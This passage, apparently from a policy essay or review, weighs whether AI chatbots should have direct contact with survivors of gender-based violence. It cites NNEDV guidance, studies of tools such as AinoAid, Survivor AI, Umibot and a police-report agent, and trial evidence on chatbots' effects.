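Spencer and Masboungi's conclusions are not fully independent of Chayn's experience. Spencer and Masboungi rely on Little Window to show that women use chatbots as crisis services, and they thank Hussain, among others, for reading drafts or discussing the article.

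### What NNEDV lets advocates do

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) has turned much of the staff-only approach into practical rules for US victim services. Its *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services* allows advocates to use AI for low-risk internal tasks, such as summarising a public report or drafting a training outline. They may also use it to translate general information when no qualified interpreter is available, as long as someone verifies the translation.

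On this view, staff keep survivors' names, stories and case details out of these tools. Programmes funded under the US Violence Against Women Act may not disclose identifying information without the survivor's written, informed and time-limited consent, with narrow exceptions. An advocate who pastes a client's story into ChatGPT shares it with a company, and NNEDV thinks this likely breaks the rule if the story identifies the client.

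NNEDV also tells programmes not to let AI assess how much danger a survivor is in, decide whether she qualifies for a service or rank the urgency of her case. Programmes should not use AI note-takers in meetings with a survivor unless she freely chooses to have one. If an advocate wants to use AI in any part of a survivor's case, the survivor must know about it, understand where her data will go and be able to refuse without losing help.

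NNEDV's rule on direct contact forbids replacing a human advocate with an "unspecialized" AI chatbot, which leaves room for a specialised one that works alongside advocates. NNEDV also lists questions for programmes that are considering a chatbot on their own website. They should find out whether the vendor trains its model on users' messages, where it stores them and for how long, who can read them, and whether the programme can delete them. If the vendor won't answer clearly and in writing, the tool is probably unsuitable for contact with survivors.

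This guidance also reveals a weakness of the staff-only approach. NNEDV warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer because it looks authoritative. It tells advocates to treat AI like an intern whose work always needs review. An overworked advocate may skip the review, and any wrong answer then reaches the survivor with the authority of someone she trusts.

### Tools built for staff

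In South Sudan, the Israeli aid organisation IsraAID built a WhatsApp bot for outreach workers in displacement camps, many of whom have little specialist training in GBV. *AnenaSawa*, the project description published by its funder, Elrha, gives a budget of £150,000 and dates of January 2024 to June 2025. The bot gives the worker questions to ask, and she enters the survivor's answers as they talk. It then alerts a social worker and suggests basic emotional support for the outreach worker to give in the meantime. The data goes to a remote server and disappears from the worker's phone.

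Staff reported 135 cases through the bot in its first three months, in late 2024, according to the Associated Press article *Can technology help more survivors of sexual assault in South Sudan?* (2025). A social worker could then arrange help within hours. Neither source mentions a language model, and the description fits a scripted program, so the benefit seems to come from getting cases to social workers faster. Elrha now lists the project as closed but has posted no evaluation, so it is unknown whether those survivors fared better than they would have with paper forms.

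One woman's experience shows both the need for such a tool and its limits. Armed men gang-raped the 28-year-old while she was collecting firewood. An aid group wrote her details on a piece of paper and told her to come back, but when she did, the staff were busy. After 72 hours she assumed it was pointless to keep trying, and weeks later she discovered she was pregnant. An immediate alert to a social worker might have prevented the pregnancy. But if she gave up after three days, she still had about two days left to take emergency contraception, and she could not have learned this from a tool for staff until a staff member reached her.

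Tech-Buddy, unlike IsraAID's bot, uses a language model. In *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues describe it as an assistant for people who help survivors of technology-facilitated abuse, such as lawyers and the volunteers who run technology clinics. They say explicitly that it is not meant for survivors to use directly. It uses retrieval, so the model works from selected documents. A volunteer typically works out what the problem might be, verifies it and then reduces the danger. Tech-Buddy could supply a checklist before a consultation, find current instructions for a phone or an account during it, and draft a summary afterwards.

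Abuse through technology is a good test of the staff-only view because correct advice can still endanger the survivor. Removing spyware or changing a password may alert the abuser, and participants in the project wanted warnings about this. One noticed that some recommendations did not mention their drawbacks. A trained consultant can ask what the abuser is likely to notice before anyone changes a setting, but a survivor following instructions alone may not know to consider this.

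All nine people Prakash and colleagues interviewed said they would use AI in some capacity, and one said they would check its answers as they would check information from any other source. These are intentions from a small preliminary study. The team is still developing Tech-Buddy and comparing it with ordinary chatbots.

Staff-facing language models have gone further in general health care. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) deployed one on WhatsApp for community health workers in India, with experts in the loop. That makes a similar tool for GBV caseworkers look feasible, but staff would have to want it. Mielismäki and Husso cite a 2019 finding that more than half of Finnish police officers and health and social workers used no tool at all to identify domestic violence. A chatbot that prompted them might help, but they might not use that either.

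### Survivors who use ChatGPT anyway

The main objection to the staff-only view is that careful organisations control only their own services. Survivors already consult ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, and can continue to even if no charity offers one. In slides for Chayn, Blum Dumontet (2026) quotes a person who can't afford a lawyer and wants someone to check an email explaining her case. Another has received frightening emails from a man's lawyer and doesn't know how to reply. ChatGPT can draft that reply within seconds, whether or not Chayn offers a chatbot. Six years after closing Little Window, Chayn was again asking how to create safer chatbots for people facing gender-based violence.

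Survivors may trust a chatbot more because a charity recommends it, so the charity takes on a responsibility that it doesn't have for ChatGPT. Its chatbot could also attract people who would otherwise have phoned. The US Hotline's chatbot, Ruth, drew far more chats than the Hotline had expected, but nobody has established what those users would have done without it. Ruth may have given them something worse if most would have called an advocate, but if most would have asked ChatGPT, it only had to be safer than ChatGPT to do some good.

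A staff-only rule therefore protects only the survivors who reach staff, though this doesn't prove that charities should build chatbots. NNEDV also advises survivors to keep personal details out of chatbots and to check important answers against a source they know to be reliable. This advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for someone who asked ChatGPT because she had no reliable source.

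## The view that direct contact is justified where nobody else is available

Some survivors have no caseworker who could check an AI system's answer before they read it, so a staff-only rule leaves them with no help at all. The argument for letting them use a chatbot anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many survivors have no human service that they can use, or none that they are willing to use.
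2. They can reach a chatbot without putting themselves in more danger.
3. Compared with no help, the chatbot will probably do them more good than harm.
4. Withholding it is therefore the worse choice.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same people. This condition is hard to meet, because the survivors with the fewest services often have no phone of their own or speak a language that AI handles poorly.

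### Having nobody to ask

Plenty of evidence shows that many survivors get no human help, even in rich countries. *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (Lombard, Butterby and colleagues, 2025) cites Finnish research in which up to 44 per cent of women who had experienced violence told nobody about it, and only a tenth reported it to the police. Ashley Rumschlag, who directs DomesticShelters.org, told Nonprofit Quarterly that many people never seek formal services because they don't want to talk to someone, and she attributes much of this to victim-blaming. Her organisation offers the chatbot Hope, so she has an interest in saying so, but the Finnish figures support her point.

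Other survivors want to talk when services are closed. *Utilizing User Preferences in Designing the AGILE Chatbot* (2023), a Kenyan study, quotes an adolescent who complained that a service was open only from 8 to 10, since "something might happen at 11 p.m. or 6 a.m."

The argument for direct contact is usually made about places without services, but a chatbot has less to offer there. It is most useful as a guide when a service exists and the survivor can't or won't use it yet. For example, it can tell her at midnight that she still has time to start drugs that prevent HIV, and she can go to the clinic in the morning. That information is of little use to her if the clinic has closed for good. The developers of AinoAid, a European domestic violence chatbot, accept in *From needs assessment to usability testing* that it can't help where services are missing. A chatbot might still help a survivor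 in such a place to recognise abuse, plan for her safety or get through the night.

### What survivors say they want and fear

AinoAid's developers interviewed 80 women who had survived domestic violence in Austria, Finland, Germany, Spain and the French island of La Réunion. Few had used a chatbot. Most preferred talking to a person but liked the idea of a chatbot for the early stage, when a woman is working out whether she is experiencing violence and where she could go. They wanted it to be available at all hours and in several languages, to leave no trace on the phone and to have an emergency button. One suggested that the chatbot could, with the survivor's consent, forward the conversation to a professional before the two spoke. The women worried that it might give false information, seem cold or fail to recognise immediate danger.

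Lombard and colleagues report interviews and focus groups with 65 survivors in seven European countries, conducted for another chatbot project, ISEDA. Survivors in countries with clear laws and funded services tended to see a chatbot as a complement to those services, while those without workable services saw it as a solution where no other option existed. A woman in Cyprus said that only a few of them had been treated humanely, and that "at least something" would be better than nothing. But all the participants insisted that technology should not replace human contact.

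ISEDA's team responded by narrowing its chatbot to information on rights, laws and local services. The chatbot uses AI only to work out what the user is asking, and the team wrote every answer in advance.

In Kenya, the AGILE researchers aimed to recruit 150 adolescents, young adults and members of sexual minorities for focus groups in Nairobi. Participants asked for Swahili and Sheng (a youth slang that mixes Swahili and English), short answers, offline use and a link to human help, such as a toll-free number. They didn't want the chatbot to ask what a survivor had been wearing. One participant disliked following links and wanted all the information in the chat, but without links, users would lose the easiest way to check an answer. Another asked whether the place the chatbot recommended would be safe for sexual minorities, and whether someone could sue a partner when the law doesn't accept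 their relationship. A referral to the nearest police station could be dangerous for survivors from sexual minorities, even if the address is correct.

These studies show that many survivors are open to the idea, but they show less about people with nobody to ask, who are the people the argument concerns. AinoAid's researchers found their interviewees mainly through victim support associations, so most had probably already found some help. The AGILE team looked for young people in and around the city, where phones with internet access are common, and didn't select them for having survived violence. The five Finnish survivors in Lombard and colleagues' study appear to be the same five Mielismäki and Husso interviewed, so the two studies should not count as separate evidence.

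AinoAid's developers tested the finished tool on 669 members of a German online panel, who were rewarded for taking part. Only 115 had personally experienced domestic violence. About 93 per cent said the chatbot felt safe to use. Helpfulness and empathy were rated lowest, though still good, at about 2.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The developers' conclusion that AinoAid is a safe and effective gateway to support goes well beyond these results. Most of the panel had no reason to consider whether a violent partner might read the chat. The developers deliberately kept survivors out of the test to avoid burdening them with an unfinished service. This was considerate, but it leaves the tool's safety for survivors untested.

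### Reaching a chatbot safely

A Finnish survivor told Lombard and colleagues that when a woman says she will call someone, the first thing an abuser does is take the phone and break it. A chatbot can't help her then, but it might help earlier, while he is out, if he doesn't check the phone when he comes back. Butterby and Lombard (2024), who work on ISEDA, point out that many apps assume a woman has private access to her phone. They add that the location function used to find nearby services can also let a perpetrator track her.

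Designers can reduce these dangers. AinoAid needs no download or registration, has a button that switches quickly to Google, and explains how to clear the browsing history. Some interviewees suggested offering access in bars and other public places, which may be safer than home. But these measures require the survivor to know how closely her partner watches her, which she may not know.

A chatbot that speaks would help a woman who can't read, but anyone in the next room may hear it. AinoAid's interviewees disagreed about whether speech or text was better, partly for this reason.

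Language is a further obstacle. One Kenyan participant found chatbots annoying because they had trouble interpreting some questions, especially from people with accents. AinoAid's makers trained it in five languages and rely on automatic translation for others, which can introduce errors into both the question and the answer. A survivor who writes that her husband "bothers" her at night may mean rape, and a literal translation could hide that. She is also less likely to find a second source in her own language that would expose the mistake.

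Even so, many people can reach a chatbot during a war. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* reports that *Friend*, a psychological first-aid chatbot on Telegram, launched on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and has reached more than 100,000 users. That count doesn't show whether *Friend* helped them or how many had survived sexual violence. *Friend* is a scripted decision tree with no AI. If a scripted tool can be made that quickly, then to be justified, a language-model chatbot has to be better than a script, not just better than nothing.

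### Whether people tell machines more

Supporters of direct contact often say that survivors will tell a machine things they would never tell a person, but the evidence is mixed. Lombard and colleagues cite research suggesting that survivors find it easier to open up to technology, while the AinoAid paper cites a finding that most people have no preference between disclosing to an AI and disclosing to a human. In *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors*, survivors expected AI chatbots to be neutral and unbiased, but the researchers cautioned that chatbots can pick up biases from their training data.

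An Italian survivor told Lombard and colleagues that disclosure is simpler over chat "as you don't see the person and you don't know them". That would also be true of a chat with an anonymous volunteer, so much of what survivors like about chatbots may come from typing to a stranger, which a charity can offer without AI.

Part of a chatbot's appeal is that no person is listening. One of AinoAid's interviewees said that a survivor quickly senses when a listener is frustrated or blames the perpetrator, and may then feel she has to defend him. She thought a robotic manner would be easier. By contrast, a Scottish survivor in Lombard and colleagues' study found it validating when listeners tried hard to look professional but were clearly horrified, and it helped her say more than she would have written. Both accounts are plausible, and they suggest that chatbots will encourage some survivors to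 disclose and discourage others.

### Evidence that chatbots do good

Most research on chatbots for survivors is about designing them. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence*, Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 studies on chatbots and partner or sexual violence, only 12 of which included survivors. Most tools for people who had already experienced violence were at an early stage, and few were publicly available.

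A scripted chatbot in South Africa provides the best evidence of an effect on violence. De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes*, recruited 19,643 young women through Facebook and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group only answered quizzes, another received a WhatsApp chatbot with information about sexual health, and a third followed a drama told mainly in voice notes. The fourth played ChattyCuz, a game in which a character like an older cousin teaches players to recognise controlling behaviour, choose someone to confide in and make a safety plan. Three months later, 55 per cent of women in the game group reported partner violence in the past month, compared with 62 per cent of the quiz group. The drama had no measurable effect on violence.

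Most participants had left before the final quiz, which casts doubt on what would otherwise be an impressive fall of seven percentage points for such a cheap intervention. About 19 per cent of the women assigned to the game answered that quiz, against about 38 per cent of the quiz-only group. If women in violent relationships were more likely to abandon the game, perhaps because a partner had seen it, the same fall could appear even if the game had no effect. De Filippo and colleagues adjusted their results, but could account only for the differences they had measured. The improvement was mainly in psychological abuse and abuse through technology, and the reduction in physical and sexual violence was small enough to be due to chance.

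The relevant trials of language-model chatbots are about mental health. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, a US university, has had the most attention. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list. Being on the waiting list is close to having nobody else available, because people on it get no help from the trial. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That figure is a change over time, and some users would have improved anyway. Some participants may have survived violence, but the trial wasn't designed to show whether Therabot helps with trauma.

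Reviews that pool many trials find smaller effects, and they disagree about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found an effect of d = −0.40. This measure is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation:

d = (chatbot average − comparison average) / standard deviation

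If scores follow a bell curve, −0.40 means that the average chatbot user ended up with fewer symptoms than about 66 per cent of the comparison group. For anxiety, the same review found an effect of −0.03 across eight studies, indistinguishable from zero. Yet *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found −0.37 for anxiety across 18 studies. Results varied so much across those 18 studies that their average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot's effect. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that most reviews have examined rule-based or retrieval-based chatbots, so they provide little evidence about generative ones.

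*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a pilot trial in Hong Kong, found that both had similar effects on anxiety and depression during the COVID-19 outbreak. But the participants came from the general population, and finding no difference in a pilot doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Language-model chatbots can probably relieve some people's depression, but whether they help someone who has just been raped is unknown. *Testing a Smartphone-Based Intervention Targeting Anxiety Sensitivity* (Short, Deguzman-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised pilot of a smartphone programme among women who had come for emergency care after a sexual assault. Researchers could test a chatbot in the same way, at least where there is an emergency department to recruit from.

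### When "nothing" is the wrong comparison

A survivor who gets a poor answer may end up worse off than one who gets none. A Finnish participant in Lombard and colleagues' study feared that a chatbot would misread a word or a connection, and that the survivor would miss the help she needed as a result. A survivor who concludes that her experience doesn't count as abuse may not ask anyone else for years. De Filippo and colleagues argue that their trial refutes the worry that digital tools cause distress, because depressive symptoms didn't rise. But they measured symptoms with two questions, which they put to the minority of women who stayed in the trial, and they tested a scripted chatbot whose every line the team had approved.

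The comparison with nothing also fails for anyone who would otherwise have called a helpline. Suppose a share *s* of a chatbot's users would have spoken to a person if the chatbot hadn't existed. Let *g* be the average gain, after subtracting any harm, for users who would have had no help, and *l* the average loss for those who would have had a person. The chatbot's average value per user is then:

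(1 − s) × g − s × l

This is positive only if *s* is less than g / (g + l). If losing a human helper does three times as much harm as the chatbot does good for someone with no help, the chatbot does more harm than good once more than a quarter of its users would otherwise have spoken to a person. In a town with no services, *s* is close to zero, so the argument is strongest there. On a national hotline's website, *s* could be large. If *g* is negative, the chatbot does harm in both settings.

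Nobody has measured *s* for a survivor chatbot, but the South African trial offers a hint. De Filippo and colleagues let participants chat with trained counsellors over WhatsApp. More than 17 per cent of women in the quiz-only and information groups expressed interest in doing so, compared with 8.4 per cent in the drama group and 6.9 per cent in the game group. The drama and the game may have met a need that participants would otherwise have taken to a counsellor, which is good if they met it well. They may also have tired participants out before they could ask for a counsellor.

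Funders can raise *s* by cutting the human service after the chatbot arrives. Lombard and colleagues worry that a chatbot could become a stopgap for governments that don't want to invest in ending abuse, and they want chatbot funding to come on top of what women's services already receive. When Butterby and Lombard wrote, ISEDA had funds to set up a pilot, but it was unclear who would pay to keep the chatbot up to date after the project ended. A town may then lose its clinic and be left with a chatbot that still lists it.

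### The right to choose whom to ask

Another argument for direct contact is that adults are entitled to decide whom or what to ask about their own lives, whether or not the contact benefits them. A survivor has more reason than most to resent someone else deciding for her. The survivor-centred approach already requires helpers to respect her choices, including unwise ones. One of AinoAid's interviewees said it had helped that nobody forced her and that someone presented her with a lot of possibilities.

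This is a good reason not to stop survivors using ChatGPT or shame them for it. It is a weaker reason for a charity to provide a chatbot, because a person's right to choose something doesn't oblige anyone to supply it, or excuse the supplier if it is faulty. The choice also has to be informed. A woman who takes a chatbot for a legal expert hasn't chosen to risk being given an invented deadline. A short warning might be enough for someone who can check the answer elsewhere, but a survivor with no other source can act on it only by giving up the help. The argument also applies only to adults, while the AGILE researchers included people aged 17 and one AinoAid interviewee wanted a version for children.

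### The survivors whom the safety condition excludes

AinoAid's developers expect their chatbot to send people to services, and Spencer and Masboungi would allow chatbots in humanitarian crises only where such services exist. The difficulty is that this condition would rule out a chatbot for a woman who has no other option because her town's clinic closed last year. It would allow one for a woman who lives near a working clinic but is too ashamed to go in, even though she could get human help tomorrow if she changed her mind.

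There is a reason for the condition. Suppose both women tell the chatbot that they are thinking of suicide. It can put the first in touch with someone nearby, and if it handles the conversation badly, a member of staff may find out and repair the damage. It can only show the second a phone number that nobody answers. Having no clinic makes the chatbot more valuable to her, but it also means there is nobody nearby who could limit the harm.

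Which of them increases faster is an empirical question that the trials above can't answer, because they measured average symptoms, mostly among people who weren't in danger from anyone. An agency could reasonably refuse to introduce a risk it can't manage, much as a doctor might withhold a drug that requires blood tests where there is no laboratory. But doctors sometimes give the drug anyway if the disease is severe enough, and some survivors' situations are comparably severe. Under a fixed rule that human services must exist nearby, an agency would decide without considering how severe a survivor's situation is.

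One argument for the rule against direct contact is that if agencies may install chatbots wherever services have closed, closing a service becomes easier to justify. The rule could therefore protect survivors in later years while leaving a woman who needs an answer tonight without one.

### Remote staff

One reply is that the helper needn't be nearby. In the South African trial, counsellors from MobieG, an organisation that already counselled young people by text, answered through the same WhatsApp account as the chatbot. 631 women, about 3 per cent of those recruited, used the counsellors. At that rate, a small team could support a very large number of users. The rate would surely be higher among people in crisis, since most of these women had responded to a Facebook advertisement and weren't looking for urgent help.

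The "chatbot or nothing" argument also has a weakness. Most language-model chatbots run on distant servers, so a survivor who can reach one could also exchange messages with a person over the same connection. The exceptions are a chatbot stored on the phone and a connection that fails for hours between messages. Otherwise, she usually lacks a paid worker who speaks her language and is awake when she writes, often because nobody has funded the staff.

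Money is still a constraint, and a team that can't answer everyone might sensibly let a chatbot handle routine questions and keep its counsellors for the rest. De Filippo and colleagues warn that an organisation like MobieG may be hard to find in other low- and middle-income countries. A counsellor hundreds of kilometres away also can't take anyone to hospital or judge from the street whether a house is safe, but she could find out by phone which clinics are open and correct the chatbot if it has sent a woman to a closed one.

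## The view that direct contact is acceptable for bounded tasks

People who hold the third view would decide task by task whether a chatbot should have direct contact with survivors. They would allow it where the task is narrow, someone can check the output, and the survivor can reach a person if something goes wrong. If a chatbot takes the routine questions, a small team of counsellors can look after many more survivors, but somebody has to decide which questions are routine, and people who hold this view think that decision is the source of most of the disagreement. A chatbot may be good enough to find an open clinic but far from good enough to say whether a survivor can safely go home tonight.

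Several organisations hold parts of this view. Child Helpline International (2026) tells child helplines that AI bots are unsuitable for emergencies and crises, including when a user feels suicidal. IREX's *Safety-by-Design in AI-Powered Tools* (2026), a training module for people who build digital products, recommends human review of high-risk interactions, which implies that other interactions do not need it.

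The three conditions reduce different parts of the risk. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *m* the chance that nobody notices before the survivor acts on it, and *h* the harm if she does:

expected harm = p × m × h

A narrow task should lower *p*, the chance of an error, because the makers can test more of what users will ask. Checking lowers *m*, the chance that an error is missed. Having a person within reach lowers *h*, the harm, because that person may be able to repair the damage. If one drafted letter in five contains an error and survivors catch nine errors out of ten, two letters in a hundred go out wrong. A tool for assessing danger that was wrong only one time in twenty would be more dangerous than the letter-drafting tool if nobody could spot its errors, because five assessments in a hundred would mislead someone and some of those mistakes could be fatal.

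### Six tasks in order of risk

The ranking below applies the three conditions to tasks that survivors bring to chatbots. It is a judgement and doesn't come from any official scale.

| Task | A typical error | Can the survivor check? | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a service | The clinic has closed | Usually, by phoning | A wasted journey, sometimes a missed medical deadline |
| Explaining a term | The definition comes from another country's law | Yes, if there is a link to a reliable source | She may decide that she has no case |
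| Drafting a letter | An invented detail or a misquoted rule | The details, but rarely the rules | The recipient refuses, or she signs something untrue |
| Preparing a report | A confused date or place | In part | An inconsistency in a criminal case |
| Assessing danger | False reassurance | Not until it is too late | Serious injury or death |
| Counselling | Agreement with her self-blame | Hardly at all | Lasting distress, or any of the harms above |

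The order can change with the survivor's circumstances. If she has two hours left to start drugs to prevent HIV, being sent to a closed clinic is much worse than having a badly worded letter sent to Instagram. Danger assessment could arguably come last, since one false reassurance can lead to a survivor's death. This ranking puts counselling last instead because it has no natural end, it produces nothing that anyone could check, and a survivor may mention a threat to her life at any point in it.

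NNEDV tells victim services not to let AI assess danger, even when an advocate is involved, and few supporters of direct contact for bounded tasks would disagree. The letter and the report are harder cases.

### How Survivor AI drafts a takedown letter

Five years after closing Little Window, Chayn returned to direct contact with survivors through a much narrower tool. Survivor AI drafts letters asking a platform to remove images or videos posted without the survivor's consent. Catalyst's *Why we need feminist AI* reports that the idea came from survivors. In it, Eva Blum-Dumontet, Chayn's head of movement building and policy, says survivors often aren't taken seriously because they don't know how to write "legal speak". Chayn first tested the idea on letters about the police's failure to investigate.

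Platforms make the writing harder because they don't share a vocabulary. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, found that they use inconsistent terms for non-consensual intimate images, so wording that matches one platform's policy may not match another's. Chayn's *Building your takedown letter* sets out how the tool works:

1. The survivor selects the platform, and the tool uses that platform's policies and procedures.
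2. She answers initial questions about the content and any earlier attempts to report it. Chayn tells her to share only what she feels comfortable with.
3. The tool may ask further questions, depending on her answers, to strengthen the request.
4. The AI composes a letter from her answers and the platform's guidelines.
5. She reviews the letter, changes whatever she likes and sends it to the platform.

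The front page of Chayn's *Survivor AI* has a sample letter that gives the dates when the content appeared and when the survivor found it, and states that the platform ignored her first report. The letter asks the platform to remove the content, prevent new uploads of it and confirm the removal. Another sample deals with an account that impersonates the survivor.

The survivor decides what to tell the tool, what the letter says and whether to send it. Catalyst described an earlier plan in which the tool itself would send requests to the police or technology companies. Chayn has also added dictation and several languages, and the tool saves her text only on her own device.

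This is still direct interaction, because nobody at Chayn reads the letter before the survivor does. But she reads it before the platform does, so she takes the caseworker's role in review before sending. She is the best person to check the letter's account of what happened to her, but she is much less able to check whether it describes the platform's rules correctly, and a confident tone won't help her notice a mistake.

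It is not known whether the letters work. In One Future Collective's *Navigating the Contradictions* (2025), Francesca Jarvis of Chayn hypothesised that platforms are more likely to remove images after a formal, platform-specific letter, and that AI can write such letters without a lawyer. She said Chayn hadn't proved either. In *Struggling to get an image or video taken down?*, Chayn asks for real cases from Instagram, TikTok, Facebook, Pornhub and OnlyFans to test the tool.

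The second hypothesis is more plausible. Stanford Law School's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* describes a similar need at a legal-aid office, where busy lawyers sometimes leave tenants to write their own letters, with mixed results. It describes language models as well suited to the job. But a fixed template with blanks might do nearly as well, and it can't invent details. Chayn's own samples are close to such a template. A good trial would compare Survivor AI with both a template and letters that survivors write unaided.

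### Why it does not converse

*Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) explains Chayn's design through users' mental models, their beliefs about what a system is and can do. Users know chat windows, the word "I" and expressions of sympathy from dealing with people. Users who respond to these cues may overestimate the system's competence, or assume that it cares about them and takes responsibility for them. They may then trust it too much or come to depend on it. The risk is greater for survivors, many of whom have already experienced impersonation or coercive control through technology.

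Survivor AI therefore uses a series of steps instead of a chatbot conversation, and it shows users which steps involve a language model. Chayn tries to provide warmth by using calming colours and letting people go at their own pace. It doesn't aim to maximise engagement, since it may be a good result if a survivor gets her letter and never comes back.

A scripted design can also keep the task from growing, as an example from IREX illustrates. A user types that she has a question about her mental health. The scripted chatbot shows a menu with resources and a live specialist, while the AI chatbot responds with an offer to listen and a question about what has been going on. IREX uses the example to explain the two technologies, but the AI chatbot's reply also makes the task larger, because it invites the user to tell her story when she had only mentioned a question.

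Rossi and colleagues make a reasonable argument, but they make it in a three-page workshop paper and didn't test it on users. Jorgensen also co-led the working group that collaborated with Chayn, so the paper isn't an independent assessment. The comparison with Little Window is also inconclusive, because the two tools differ in purpose as well as interface. Survivor AI's users might mistake it for a person less often simply because they came for a letter.

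Another team chose a human-like design for Umibot, an Australian chatbot that addresses image-based sexual abuse, which includes taking, faking or sharing intimate images without consent and threatening to share them. *A 'design justice' approach to developing digital tools for addressing gender-based violence* (Henry, Witt and Vasil, 2024) describes how the team consulted researchers, survivors and support services, then gave Umibot a character meant to resemble a "trusted advisor". Some people see the drawing as a robot with an antenna, and others see a woman with a headscarf or a bob.

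Henry and colleagues let survivors type freely because they wanted the exchange to feel human, but they rejected generative AI in case it produced something harmful. Their chatbot, Umibot, matches what a user types against thousands of phrases that the team entered by hand, then answers only from more than 500 pages of content the team wrote. Chayn instead uses a language model to write but not to chat. Both approaches remove some of the risk of a language-model chatbot, but there is no evidence yet about which removes more.

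### A chatbot that drafts a report for the police

*An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (Falduti and Radu, 2025) describes a pilot conversational agent, running on GPT-4o mini, that helps survivors of image-based abuse draft a formal report they can send to both the police and the platform. The agent is meant to ease the anxiety of facing a blank form, which volunteers in an earlier study felt even though they were only simulating a report.

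The survivor chooses a language. The agent then asks short questions, one at a time, about where she is now, where the incident happened, when it happened and when she discovered it. Where she is now determines which authority to contact, and where the incident happened may determine which country's courts are responsible. She describes the events in her own words and says whether she can still access the material. The agent doesn't ask for her name. It summarises her answers, asks her to confirm them and writes the report, with a blank for her personal details.

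Falduti and Radu tested it with three experts and no survivors. One expert was a lawyer who had worked in court, one had 30 years in law enforcement, and one had worked in a court and a public prosecutor's office. The experts rated whether the information was sufficient to start the justice process, whether the instructions were accurate and effective, and whether the text was usable for reporting to a platform. All nine ratings in the published table are "agree" or "strongly agree". But Falduti and Radu write in the text that the first expert rated the effectiveness of the instructions as poor, and that the law enforcement officer doubted whether platforms would engage effectively.

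The sample report has problems that its tidy format makes easy to miss. In it, a survivor in Germany has found intimate pictures of herself on WhatsApp and suspects her former partner. Under "Location of the Incident", the agent wrote "Unknown, assumed to involve the ex-partner", which puts a suspicion about a person in a field meant for a place. The report also includes a demand for legal proceedings, which a survivor may not intend if she only wants the pictures removed.

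After the report, the agent tells her to call the German police on 112, but that is Germany's fire and ambulance number, and the police emergency number is 110. The mistake probably comes from Falduti and Radu's instructions, which give 112 for all of Europe, so a more capable model might repeat it. Falduti and Radu acknowledge that they still need to test the agent with lay users and add helplines and legal aid. Their conclusion that current AI can guide survivors "on the right path" is premature after a test with three experts.

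### What proponents ask of the design

Most proponents want a chatbot to tell users plainly that it is a machine and what it can't do. Little Window's users overlooked such a notice, so the rest of the design also has to make this clear.

Supporters of this view also don't want the AI system to press survivors for detail. Survivor AI lets people leave things out, and Falduti and Radu limit their agent to what the report needs. But legal experts who assessed an earlier reporting chatbot wanted it to get specific, unique details from survivors as early as possible. Leaving out these questions may weaken the report, but asking them may distress a survivor when nobody is there to notice.

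Umibot has a quick-exit button and keeps no record of conversations. Its website explains how to use a safer device and delete browsing history.

The best-known guidance on handover is UNICEF's *Safer Chatbots*, which covers chatbots for children and young people. UNICEF notes that people disclose life-threatening situations even to chatbots not designed for this. For chatbots without AI, it recommends a list of high-risk keywords and a "safe word" that the user can type at any time. Either brings up a compassionate message with contact details for reliable services. This is a referral, not a full handover, because no person joins the conversation.

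Under the longer guide, UNICEF's *Safer chatbots* (2022), chatbot makers review their existing safeguards and hold a workshop with stakeholders before choosing referral services and keywords. UNICEF piloted the method on chatbots in Tanzania, Uganda and Bulgaria. It calls keyword detection "an imperfect solution" that misses more nuanced disclosures, but considers it better than no detection. Umibot works similarly, answering a message such as "my husband scares me" with a sympathetic reply and a list of services. Without that rule, it might reply that it is still learning and ask the user to rephrase.

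Proponents also want survivors to take part in the design. Chayn held two workshops with 12 survivors each and a test with 39, and says it consulted 70 survivors from more than 20 countries overall. It paid workshop participants and offered them therapy sessions afterwards. Chayn could learn from this what survivors want from a letter, but not whether a platform will act on it. Consultation can also lead to different design choices. Umibot's makers gave it a human-like character on the advice of the people they consulted.

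Specialists may notice problems that users don't. Signpost, a humanitarian information service, found that its chatbots were telling users what to do in an authoritative tone. Its protection officers objected to this "directive language", and Signpost began to track it in tests. A survivor in a hurry might have welcomed a firm instruction, even though the decision should have been hers.

Henry and colleagues list four earlier chatbots that have closed, including South Africa's rAInbow, and suspect that many of them closed because they were expensive to develop and maintain.

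### When the survivor brings something else

The main weakness of this view is that a survivor may write about things outside the task the tool is limited to. A woman asked when a video appeared may also write that the man who posted it is outside her door. The task then changes from drafting a letter to assessing danger, even though she is still using the same tool. Chayn's outline of Survivor AI's steps doesn't mention a check for such messages, though the tool may have one. For emotional support, Chayn directs users to a directory of services. This only partly meets the condition that a survivor can reach a person, because she has to find a service and contact it herself.

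Makers of information tools expect some users to go beyond asking for information. Child Rights Connect's *Advisy monitoring framework* (2026) has monitors look for children who seem to be using its chatbot as a companion or for emotional support. They also check whether the chatbot gave a generic reply to an apparent disclosure of reprisals or persecution. These checks can improve the chatbot for later users, but they may come too late to help the child who made the disclosure.

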